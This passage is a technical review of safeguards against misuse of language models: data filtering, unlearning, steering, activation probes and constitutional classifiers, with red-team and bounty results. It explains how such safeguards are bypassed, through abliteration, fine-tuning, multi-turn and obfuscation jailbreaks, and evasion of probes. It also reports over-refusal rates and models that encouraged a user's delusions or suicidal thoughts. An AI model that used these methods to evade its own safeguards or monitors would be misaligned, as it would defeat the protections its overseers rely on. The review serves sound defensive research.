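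Filtering also seems to work much better against some harms than others. In their review of open-weight safety, Casper and colleagues conclude that it works for whole areas of science or engineering, but not for narrower scientific topics or for tendencies such as writing toxic text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because technical facts come from a small share of documents, whereas a model can be rude or compliant without any special knowledge. It is also unclear whether filtering could separate offensive hacking from defensive security, because the two rely on much of the same knowledge.

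The developer must also choose the filter before training begins. Casper and colleagues point out that a mistake may not show up until the end of a long training run, and fixing it could mean starting again. They leave open whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need stricter filters.

### Filtering tokens and other approaches

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole document, even if only one paragraph is dangerous. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead use a classifier to flag individual tokens. The model either reads a flagged token without learning to predict it, or sees a placeholder instead. They tested this by trying to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

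Token filtering removed as much medical ability as document filtering, with less damage to ability in biology. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and their answers to ordinary health questions were a tenth as likely to be correct as those of unfiltered models. Filtering became more effective as the models grew. At the largest size, an unfiltered model needed about 1/7,000 as much computing to predict medical text as well as a token-filtered model, and around 1/30 as much to match a document-filtered one.

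The 7,000 figure describes pretraining, so an attacker wouldn't necessarily need 7,000 times as much effort. Rathi and Radford report that filtering was ten times more robust to adversarial fine-tuning than a leading unlearning method. That is a big improvement, but Che and colleagues had undone unlearning methods in 16 fine-tuning steps or fewer.

The study also addresses the objection that a model has to understand a danger to refuse to help with it. Earlier researchers found that removing toxic text from training data could make it harder to train a model to respond properly to toxic requests. Rathi and Radford found the opposite for medicine, where the token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did.

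Another approach lets the model learn the dangerous material, but only in a part that the developer can remove. Cloud and colleagues proposed this in 2024 under the name *gradient routing*, and Shilov and colleagues took it up in 2025. During training, text labelled as dangerous updates only certain weights, and the developer deletes those weights before release. The labels may not have to be perfect, because once part of the network specialises in a subject, the model may also use that part to learn from unlabelled dangerous text. But any knowledge that ends up in other weights will remain after the deletion.

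A developer can also train a new model to imitate the outputs of an unlearned one, which is called distillation. The new model never receives the old weights, so it should not learn knowledge that was hidden in them and never appeared in the outputs. Lee and colleagues tried this in 2025, and Rathi and Radford report that the new model can match one trained only on harmless data. The approach is promising, but O'Brien and colleagues note that the experiments used models of at most 500 million parameters and attacks of at most 500 steps. The developer also has to pay for a second round of training.

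### Testing the worst case before release

A developer may doubt that any of these safeguards will last. OpenAI had this doubt before it released gpt-oss in August 2025, and tried to estimate how dangerous the model would be if a skilled attacker removed its safeguards. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

The researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the resources to build a comparable model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut refusals almost to zero with little loss of general ability. They then trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The biology training included web browsing, practice finding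 errors in laboratory protocols, and several public datasets, among them WMDP itself.

The attack had a large effect on some of the biology tests. On one set of written questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat human experts. The fine-tuned version still did worse than experts at finding errors in protocols. On OpenAI's four biology tests, it beat the closed o3 model by one point on one test and trailed it on the other three. It scored about the same as o3 on tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit.

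OpenAI had already judged that o3 was below its "High" threshold for biological risk, which a model reaches if it can give novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that its safety advisory group found the fine-tuned gpt-oss to be below the High threshold too, for both biology and cybersecurity. It also reports that another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss on most of the biology tests.

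This is a sensible way to test an open model, because the conclusion doesn't depend on the safeguards surviving. But the test only measures what one team's best effort could get out of the model in 2025, and an attacker with better methods or tools might get more out of the same weights. The argument also works only while the model is too weak to be very dangerous. If the fine-tuned version had reached the threshold, the test would have been a reason to withhold the weights, but it wouldn't have made them safer.

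Wallace and colleagues also report a disappointing result for filtering. OpenAI had filtered gpt-oss's pretraining data for hazardous biology and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. They compared gpt-oss with the closed o4-mini, which did not have the same reduction, and found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. This is good evidence that mild reductions do little. But a model can still learn a lot from half a dataset, so the result is weak evidence about a filter as strict as the one in Deep Ignorance.

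### The price of undoing a filter

OpenAI assumed an attacker with millions of dollars, but the longest attack in Deep Ignorance would cost about $200 in computing, by a rough 2026 estimate. It took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 GPUs, at around $6 per GPU-hour. If $200 is enough to undo the filter, the cost won't deter many people who could afford a laboratory.

The cost may be higher for larger models. A simple way to describe this is

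C = C₀(N/N₀)ᵏ

where C₀ is the cost of attacking a model with N₀ parameters, C is the cost for a model with N parameters, and k determines how quickly the cost grows. If k is 1, a model ten times larger costs ten times as much to attack. If k is 2, it costs a hundred times as much.

Suppose a developer releases a 70-billion-parameter model and wants the attack to cost more than $10,000 for the next three years. If the price of computing falls by a factor of 1.4 each year, the attack's cost will fall by a factor of 1.4³, or about 2.74, so it must start at about $27,400. That is 137 times the $200 estimate for a 7-billion-parameter model. If cost grows with model size to the power k, a model ten times larger needs 10ᵏ to equal 137, so k must be about 2.1.

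This requirement is hard to meet. Each training step on a model ten times larger needs about ten times as much computing, so k would be 1 if the attacker needed the same number of steps. The attack would then cost $2,000 at release and about $730 three years later. For k to reach 2.1, the larger model would also have to take about 14 times as many steps. It seems at least as likely that it would take fewer, since larger models usually learn more from each example.

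The answer changes a lot with the assumptions. The 1.4-fold fall covers only cheaper hardware. If better algorithms also cut the computing needed by a factor of three each year, the total fall is 4.2-fold. These are the values of k the developer would then need:

| Model size | Cost falls 1.4-fold a year | Cost falls 4.2-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| 700 billion parameters | 1.1 | 1.8 |

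Nobody appears to have published a measurement of k for any safeguard. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models got larger, which is encouraging, but they measured pretraining efficiency in models far smaller than these.

The $200 starting point is also very uncertain. It is the price of the longest attack that O'Brien and colleagues tried, and the filtered models were still showing resistance when it ended, so a full recovery could cost more, although a more efficient attack could cost less. The price also depends on the rental rate, and at $3 per GPU-hour the same attack would cost about $100. WMDP is only a proxy for the ability to help with a real weapon, so nobody knows how much training would restore that ability.

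The estimate also leaves out the attacker's data and expertise. O'Brien and colleagues think good data could be the main obstacle, perhaps costing tens of thousands of dollars, and they cite the $200,000 spent on WMDP. That comparison is weak because, according to Li and colleagues, the $200,000 was the cost of the benchmark questions. The biology text for unlearning came from papers in PubMed, a public index of medical research. Truly dangerous material could be much harder to collect.

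A safeguard can't make an attack more expensive than training a comparable model from scratch, because a well-funded attacker would train the model instead of undoing the filter. The cost of training is also falling.

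## Steering and monitoring activations

A company that runs its own model can watch or change the activations while the model writes its answer, so it doesn't have to rely on safe weights alone. A safety guarantee at this layer is a claim that if an input from a stated class of attackers would lead to a harmful answer, a monitor will raise an alarm or an intervention will disrupt the answer.

Developers can train a model so that its activations on harmful text become useless, change the activations during each request (steering), or just read them with a probe. Only the first method changes the model's weights.

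### The refusal direction

Attackers can change activations too, which makes it harder for this layer to carry a safety guarantee. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters, and found that removing a single pattern from the activations suppressed refusal, while adding it caused refusal. Such a pattern is called a direction, and activations can contain it to varying degrees. With the direction added, one model answered a question about the health benefits of yoga by warning that yoga could be dangerous.

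Arditi and colleagues show that permanently editing a model's weights has exactly the same effect as erasing a direction on every request, and anyone can then run the edited model with ordinary software. The edit cost less than $5 in computing for a 70-billion-parameter model, and Llama 3 70B's MMLU score went from 79.9% to 79.8%. Kuo and colleagues later used this method, called abliteration, against TAR and SEAM.

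The weights and the activations are therefore not independent layers. Someone who finds a weakness in the activations can exploit it by editing the weights, then release the modified model for anyone to download. A developer who adds a steering safeguard to refusal training could also be wrong to count them as two defences, if both rely on the same direction.

Later work has complicated the idea of a single refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found different directions for 11 kinds of refusal, although steering along any of them led to much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) reports that a refusal vector kept most of its effect after about 40% of its numbers were deleted at random, so the signal is quite redundant. These findings don't help the defender much,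 because an attacker doesn't have to fully understand refusal to make one edit that works well enough.

*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes work by Zhao and colleagues that separated a direction for refusing from a direction for recognising harm. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal, but the activations still represented the request as harmful. A probe for harm could therefore catch requests that the model no longer refuses.

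### Training a model to scramble harmful activations

Refusal training mostly affects how an answer begins, and the harmful ability remains intact when a jailbreak gets past the opening. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tried to disrupt the activations that produce the harmful answer itself.

Their method, Circuit Breakers, uses one set of harmful answers and another of ordinary conversations. For many of the harmful examples, the researchers removed the request and kept the answer, so that the model would process the harmful text instead of refusing. The program runs each text through both the original model and the new one, then trains the new one to minimise

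L = c₁ · max(0, cos(h₀(x_f), h(x_f))) + c₂ · ‖h₀(x_r) − h(x_r)‖

Here x_f is harmful text, x_r is ordinary text, h₀ is the original model's activations and h is the new model's. As in SEAM, the cosine is 0 when the two directions are at right angles. If the original activation were (3, 4), a new activation of (4, −3), which has the same length but is at right angles to it, would bring the first term to 0. Because of the maximum, training doesn't push activations past a right angle. The second term, as in RMU, keeps activations on ordinary text where they were. Training starts with all the weight on the first term and ends with the two terms weighted equally.

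On Llama 3 8B, Circuit Breakers cut the average attack success rate from 38.1% to 3.8% across nine attacks and a test with plain harmful requests. Scores on general benchmarks fell by less than 1%, but those benchmarks didn't measure refusals of ordinary requests, which rose from 2.2% to 6.2% in a separate test. A further version called Cygnet, which combined Circuit Breakers with other controls on activations, lowered the average attack success rate to 0.8%.

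Zou and colleagues argue that the method should work against any attack, because the activations behind a harmful answer don't depend on the prompt that led to it. The argument depends on that premise, which holds only if the training examples cover the different ways a model can represent harmful text. Their own results gave some reason to doubt this. When they trained on one category of harm at a time, the protection was strongest for harms close to the training examples, and training on a narrow category such as cybercrime carried over less well to other categories.

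*Latent adversarial training* doesn't choose in advance where harmful activations should go. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, split the network into an early part f and a late part g, and disturb the activations that pass between them. They train the weights θ to minimise

Σ L(g(f(x) + δ), y)

where x is a harmful request, y is a refusal, and δ is the disturbance. At each step the program first searches for a δ, within a size limit, that makes a harmful answer as likely as possible. It then updates the weights so that the model refuses anyway. This is the adversarial training that Mądry and colleagues used on image classifiers, with the attack moved from the input to the middle of the network. In practice the researchers disturbed four network layers at once.

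On Llama 3 8B, an attack that writes the start of the model's answer succeeded 48.8% of the time against the original model, 13.5% after extra refusal training, and 6.8% with latent adversarial training added. The success rate of a gradient attack fell from 19.7% to 0.9%. The MMLU score dropped from 63.8% to 61.3%. The new method doesn't account for all of the improvement, because this version also used an older technique that perturbs the numbers representing the prompt.

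### What later tests found

The attacks in both papers were mostly automated and fit in a single message. Li, Han and colleagues (2024) hired experienced testers for *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* and gave them an ordinary chat window. Each tester had up to 30 minutes per attempt, and up to three testers could work independently on the same request.

The testers succeeded against Cygnet on 70.4% of 240 harmful requests. In the original paper, all but one of the attacks had a 0% success rate against Cygnet. The testers also broke the basic Circuit Breakers model, in an average of 13.9 minutes per successful attempt, and the model with latent adversarial training, in an average of 17.3 minutes. About 92% of all successful attacks took more than one message.

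Cygnet had resisted automated attacks better than basic Circuit Breakers, but human attackers broke Cygnet more often. A developer who had used the automated scores to choose between them would have picked the weaker defence against human attackers.

Zou and colleagues had said they focused on single-turn conversations, so these results don't contradict their measurements. But the results do undermine the argument that the method works regardless of the attack. A conversation that approaches a harmful subject gradually probably produces activations unlike the ones the model was trained to scramble.

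Multi-turn attacks don't require a human attacker. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) used a language model to attack the Circuit Breakers version of Llama 3 8B over several turns, and an automatic judge counted 54.2% of the attempts as successful. The judge's verdicts sometimes differed from the researchers', so the true rate could be quite different. The defence was also vulnerable to single-message attacks. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, reached a 100% success rate with a few changes to one of the original attacks.

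### Steering a model while it runs

Steering leaves the weights alone and changes the activations on each request. *AdaSteer* (2025) sets out the usual procedure. A developer runs the model on examples that show some behaviour, such as refusal, and on examples that don't. The difference between the activations gives a steering vector v. When the model is in use, the program adds a multiple of this vector to the activation h for each token at a chosen network layer:

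h′ = h + λv

λ sets how strongly the activation is steered. With v = (1, −2) and λ = 0.5, an activation of (3, 3) becomes (3.5, 2). A larger λ makes refusal more likely, but it also moves the activation further from those the later layers processed in training.

*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates activations into many features, to strengthen the feature for refusal. The model resisted jailbreaks better but did worse on several unrelated benchmarks. Strengthening a feature connected with philosophy lowered scores similarly, so the problem seems to come from this kind of steering in general.

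An obvious remedy is to steer only when a request looks dangerous. *AlphaSteer* (2025) describes an early version of this from 2024, called CAST, which classifies each prompt from its activations before deciding whether to intervene. *FineSteer* (2026) compared conditional methods with methods that steer on every request, all applied to Llama 3.1 8B as defences against jailbreaks:

| Steering method | Answers safe questions that sound dangerous | Competition mathematics | School mathematics |
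|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.8% | 51% | 87% |
| BiPO, always on | 8.4% | 3% | 16% |
| TruthFlow, always on | 66.4% | 28% | 74% |
| AlphaSteer, conditional | 88.0% | 55% | 91% |
| FineSteer, conditional | 90.6% | 52% | 89% |

Always-on BiPO made the model nearly unusable, while the conditional methods barely reduced its performance on these tests. But conditional methods steer the model only when a check detects a harmful request. If an attacker can disguise the request well enough to pass the check, the steering never starts.

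*Activation capping* is a more restrained form of conditional steering. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction that separates a model's usual helpful manner from its behaviour when it plays other characters. Many jailbreaks work by giving the model a character who would answer the question. The program measures how far each activation lies along the assistant direction v, and steps in only if the result is below a floor τ:

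h′ = h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Suppose the floor is 5. An activation that measures 7 stays as it is, and one that measures 2 gets 3 units of v added to bring it up to the floor.

The researchers set the floor near the typical value for ordinary assistant answers and applied it at 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. This cut harmful responses to 1,100 persona-based jailbreak prompts by nearly 60%, without reducing performance across four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and emotional intelligence.

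Without capping, these jailbreaks worked between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time on the models in the study, so after a 60% cut, more than a quarter would probably still succeed. The prompts also came from a fixed collection, and the researchers used this type of prompt to choose their settings. They did not design any attacks specifically to get around capping.

Capping may be more valuable when there is no attacker, because the cap doesn't have to withstand someone trying to beat it. In long simulated conversations about emotional problems or AI consciousness, the models drifted away from their usual manner without any jailbreak. In one case Qwen encouraged a user's delusions, and in another Llama encouraged suicidal thoughts. Replaying the same messages with capping produced much more sensible answers, though these are only case studies with simulated users.

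Adaptive tests of steering are still uncommon. *CounterSteer* (2026) tests a steering defence that protects agents from prompt injection. On gpt-oss-20b, the defence withstood every adaptive attacker in the study that tried to make the agent use the wrong tool. It was weaker against attackers who changed the details of a tool's use, such as the account to which a legitimate payment is sent. In the main comparison, attacks compromised the agent between 0.6% and 9.1% of the time, and the agent kept at least 90% of its normal performance on ordinary tasks. These results are encouraging for agents exposed to a stranger's instructions, but they provide little evidence about users who ask for dangerous knowledge themselves.

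Steering can also change behaviour the developer didn't mean to change. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three open models, and found side effects throughout. Sometimes strengthening one behaviour increased a second, while strengthening the second reduced the first. The similarity between two steering vectors explained at most 23% of these effects, so a developer can't rule out side effects by checking that the vectors point in different directions. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites earlier work in which steering made models more vulnerable to jailbreaks. Anyone who steers a model for safety therefore needs to repeat the other safety tests with steering switched on.

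### Reading activations with a probe

A probe changes nothing in the model's calculation, so it avoids these side effects. The simplest kind raises an alarm when

w·h > t

where h is an activation, w is a list of learned numbers of the same length, and t is a threshold. The program multiplies each number in h by the matching number in w and adds up the results. With w = (2, −1) and h = (3, 1), the score is 5, so a threshold of 4 would trigger the alarm. To train the probe, the developer collects activations from harmful and harmless examples and adjusts w until the harmful ones score higher. The threshold then sets the balance between missed attacks and false alarms.

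Probes take little compute because they use representations the model has already computed from the text. Zou and colleagues tried them in 2024 with the same data they had used for Circuit Breakers. On Llama 3 8B, attacks succeeded 32.6% of the time with ordinary refusal training, 9.0% with a linear probe added and 3.1% with Circuit Breakers. The probe and Circuit Breakers refused the same share of ordinary requests. However, the attackers didn't know about the probe, so this test was easier than one where they did.

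Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic compared probes with separate classifiers in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025). They trained both on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons. The best probes did at least as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the model they were guarding, and needed almost no extra computation. Retraining only the model's last network layer as a classifier worked better still, slightly outperforming a separate classifier a quarter of the model's size.

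Long prompts are a problem for the simplest probes, which average their scores over every token. If 100 dangerous tokens in a 10,000-token prompt each score 1 and the rest score 0, the average is only 0.01. Cunningham and colleagues therefore also used a moving average, which gives half its weight to the newest token and half to the previous average, and kept the highest value it reached. Five dangerous tokens in a row raise the moving average from 0 to 0.97, however long the prompt is.

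The tests used fixed data. Some of the prompts came from people who had attacked other Anthropic classifiers, but those people had never seen these probes. Cunningham and colleagues say that probes could be less robust than separate classifiers under direct attack, partly because a probe sits inside the model that the attacker is manipulating.

Google DeepMind now uses probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in its Gemini models. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe what it took to make them practical. They trained on short prompts and tested on harder material, including prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Their chosen probe takes a weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest. These are some of the error rates, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as a conventional classifier for comparison:

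| Test | Simple average | Moving average | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed attacks in very long prompts | 99.1% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks over several turns | 63.3% | 5.4% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Missed attacks disguised by another model | 47.6% | 14.2% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| False alarms on ordinary very long prompts | 0.5% | 13.6% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
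| False alarms on harmless security conversations | 8.2% | 75.4% | 11.5% | 19.7% |

The simple average was useless on long prompts. The moving average caught nearly everything but raised far too many false alarms, probably because a million harmless tokens will usually include a few suspicious ones in a row. The chosen probe is a reasonable compromise and takes less than a ten-thousandth of the compute of a language model. Kramár and colleagues got their best results by sending the roughly 8% of requests with unclear scores to Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the margins of error were wide.

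The chosen probe missed 42.5% of the attacks, which is worrying because the attacker was weak. Kramár and colleagues call the test adaptive red teaming, but another Gemini model had disguised each request in a single attempt, with no feedback from the probe. They acknowledge that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks.

Better training can fix some probe errors. Developers usually label whole conversations, but a probe scores each token, and a harmful conversation may start innocently. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) average the scores over a short window and focus training on the tokens that matter most to the label, so the probe doesn't have to flag an innocent opening. On fixed jailbreak data, the resulting probes were about as robust as small separate classifiers. Because the two made different mistakes,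 Anthropic combined them in a larger production system.

### Why a probe leaves room for error

A linear probe reduces each activation to a single number, its score. In LFM2-8B-A1B, where an activation has 2,048 numbers, the activation can change in 2,047 independent directions without affecting the score. For example, a probe on three numbers with weights w = (1, 0, 0) and a threshold of 2 raises an alarm at (3, 1, 5) but not at (1, 40, −7), and changing the second and third numbers would not affect either result.

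This can matter because training doesn't ensure that the model can produce harmful answers only when w·h is high. Training finds a direction that separates the harmful examples from the harmless ones, and many directions may do so equally well. The one it finds might reflect the examples' subject or style. An attacker could then lower w·h by changing the style, while the model did the harmful task with information stored in other directions.

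More probes help only a little, since a hundred of them would still leave 1,948 directions unmeasured. A non-linear probe can draw a curved boundary instead of a flat one, but where it draws that boundary still depends on its training examples.

An attacker who can only write prompts can't set the activations to arbitrary values, and a monitor that reads every token forces them to stay below the threshold for the whole answer. Many of the combinations of activations that a probe doesn't read may be impossible to reach with any text. But nobody knows how to list the reachable ones for a large model, so testing can measure a probe's resistance to attack but can't guarantee it. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) describes earlier work in which attackers defeated such monitors by optimising against them.

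### When the attacker runs the model

Someone who downloads a model can leave out the probe or the steering code, so neither protects against them. Both remain useful to a business that runs an open model for its own customers, because the customers can only send queries. Attackers can also use steering themselves. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that simple arithmetic on the activations was enough to bypass safety training without retraining.

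A developer could also build steering into a model's weights before releasing it. This is easy because adding the same vector on every request is equivalent to changing a constant inside the network. But it is the same always-on steering that did so much damage in the FineSteer comparison, and an attacker who worked out the vector could subtract it. Capping is harder to build in because it changes only some activations.

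Circuit Breakers and latent adversarial training are more robust because they come with the weights and the attacker has to undo them. Circuit Breakers gives useful protection against someone who only edits activations. In the original tests, an attack that steered Llama 3 8B away from refusal succeeded 91.2% of the time without it and 8.7% with it. O'Brien and colleagues chose it as a baseline because an earlier comparison had found it the most tamper-resistant method available, and they found that adding latent adversarial training made little overall difference. But an attacker who can edit activations can also fine-tune the model, which usually undoes such safeguards within a few hundred steps.

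## Classifiers that read inputs and outputs

A company can also leave the model unchanged and screen each conversation with a separate classifier, usually a smaller fine-tuned language model. If the classifier's estimate of harm passes a threshold, the service stops the response. A safety guarantee at this layer is a claim that whenever an attacker from a stated class gets the model to write prohibited material, the classifier will stop the response before the attacker receives enough of it to be useful.

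The safety guarantee a classifier can give depends on what it reads as well as how accurate it is. Suppose a user gets a model to use "food flavourings" as code for certain dangerous chemicals and then to write instructions in that code. The response looks like a recipe, so a classifier that reads only the response can't reliably catch it, even if it never makes a mistake on plain text.

The threshold matters too, so any figure for robustness needs to come with the share of ordinary requests that the same system refuses.

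### Training from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the system Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The system starts with a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what the model may and may not discuss. For example, it allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

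A language model without safety training uses these rules to write thousands of harmful and harmless requests and answers. Other programs translate and rephrase these examples or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic trains the classifiers on the results, so the classifiers rely on learned judgement even where the written rules are clear. To cover a new danger, the company edits the rules and generates new examples.

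The first generation used two classifiers. One read the user's input, and the other read the model's output as it appeared. Training for the output classifier minimises

L = λ·L_next + Σ L_BCE(y, pₜ)

where y is 1 if the complete response is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and pₜ is the classifier's estimate after t tokens. L_BCE grows as the estimate moves away from y, the sum runs over every token, and L_next is the ordinary language-model loss, with weight λ. The classifier therefore learns to predict from an unfinished response whether the whole will be harmful. If its estimates after four tokens are 0.02, 0.05, 0.3 and 0.8 and the threshold is 0.5, the service stops the response at the fourth token.

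The rest of the software has to act on the classifier's flag. During testing, a programming fault let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a response, which made one attack seem to defeat the whole system.

### The bounty and the public challenge

Sharma and colleagues focused on universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on most or all prohibited questions. They reasoned that a novice who wants to make a weapon needs detailed, reliable help with many steps. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a good answer at each of ten steps, the chance of getting all ten is only 0.6%. That calculation treats the steps as independent and allows one try at each, so it overstates the protection against someone who can keep trying.

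Anthropic first ran a private bounty, offering up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer ten prohibited questions. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (error range about 3,200 to 7,400). None of their 113 reports contained a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten questions in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. Many of the better attempts reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, or produced answers so long that the automatic grader found enough matching terms. Sharma and colleagues concluded that these participants had mostly beaten the grader rather than the classifiers.

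But this prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic couldn't have sold it. A later version used smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted subjects. In an automated test, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. In the sample of 5,000 conversations, that increase in refusals was a difference of about 19 conversations, too few to be statistically significant.

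In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try for a week to get a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's account, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four of them succeeded on all eight questions, none before the last two days. One used a universal jailbreak, and another used one that Anthropic considered borderline universal. The company paid the four a total of $55,000.

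The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could investigate people who kept triggering them. But a real attacker can take longer than a week and has no reason to report a success. The system clearly made universal jailbreaks hard to find, but the challenge showed within days that the bounty result was not a guarantee.

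### The exchange classifier and the cascade

In their January 2026 paper on Constitutional Classifiers++, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe two general weaknesses that further testing exposed in the first generation of classifiers. In a *reconstruction attack*, the attacker splits a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces and has the model reassemble them. In an *output obfuscation attack*, the model writes its answer in a disguised form. Both attacks exploit classifiers that read the input and the output separately.

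These attacks also make the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tried two of them on Claude Opus 4 with GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. The gap between the two results suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

To address this, Anthropic built an *exchange classifier*, which judges the response together with the conversation that led to it. In the food-flavouring example, it would see both the code and the recipe. It used 50% more compute than the earlier pair of classifiers, so Anthropic then built a cascade, in which a lightweight first stage screens every exchange and sends the suspicious ones to a better classifier. The first stage can be oversensitive because a false alarm only leads to a second check.

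In the final version, the first stage is a probe on the guarded model's activations, and the second is a classifier based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. For an exchange that reaches the second stage, the final score is

z = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier

With a probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −3, the weighted total is −0.25. If the threshold is 0, a strongly negative classifier score can therefore outweigh a probe score that suggests harm. Because this system combines safeguards at two layers, its results can't show how well a text classifier would work alone.

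Anthropic paid people to attack each version. It counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it answered more than five of eight prohibited questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model:

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attackers' queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Cost relative to first generation | Refusals in normal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100% | 0.073% |
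| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final system withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks, and none of them answered all eight questions at the required level of detail.

The large fall in the vulnerability rate is based on very few events. If the final system had been no better than the rebuilt first generation, attackers would have found an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries. Assuming vulnerabilities are independent events, they would still have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none. However, Anthropic gave attackers of the last two systems sample questions with grading criteria, and raised the top reward to $35,000. These changes should have helped the attackers, so the real improvement may be larger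 than the table shows.

The bounty also missed some attacks. Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The footnote doesn't apply to the final system, but that system's bounty could have missed attacks too.

### Different figures for the same paper

Published summaries of this work give different numbers because they describe different systems in the table. An earlier conference abstract reports a 5.4-fold cut in compute, a 0.036% refusal rate and more than 560,000 queries for the cascade without a probe. The final abstract reports a 40-fold cut, a 0.05% refusal rate and over 1,700 hours of testing for the system with the probe. Both cuts are relative to the exchange classifier.

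Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new safeguards add about 1% to the compute needed to run the model. The table lists 3.5% because it measures the new safeguards' compute as a share of what the old safeguards used. If the old safeguards added about 23.7% to the model's compute, 3.5% of that is about 0.8%, which is consistent with the reported 1%.

Anthropic also advertises an 87% fall in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The starting figure comes from the 2025 paper, which used different classifiers and a different sample of traffic. The fall is only about a third when measured against the rebuilt first generation in the table. The final system refuses slightly more than the two versions before it, and its main advantage over them is using much less compute.

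### One million exchanges

Anthropic measured the final system's rates on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Out of a million exchanges:

- 945,000 would pass the probe and go no further.
- 55,000 would go to the second classifier, which would help clear 54,500 of them.
- 500 would end in a refusal.

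So the system could wrongly refuse at most 500 exchanges. The true number is a little lower because some of the flagged exchanges will be real attacks. If there were 20 attacks in the million and the system caught them all, it would wrongly refuse 480 exchanges, and 96% of its refusals would be mistakes. That share is normal for a detector of something very rare and doesn't mean the detector is bad.

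At the rate in the 2025 paper, the classifiers would have added 3,800 refusals, and the original prototype would have refused 440,000 exchanges. An average can also hide differences between users. Sharma and colleagues found that the extra refusals were more noticeable on chemistry questions, so a chemistry teacher would probably be refused far more often than once in 2,000 exchanges.

### How long a break takes

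Every known system eventually fails, so the useful measure of a safeguard is the effort needed to break it. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute reports that testers broke every system, but the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models over six months. Davies attributes the gains to engineering work on safeguards, since more capable models weren't much harder to break and benchmark scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance.

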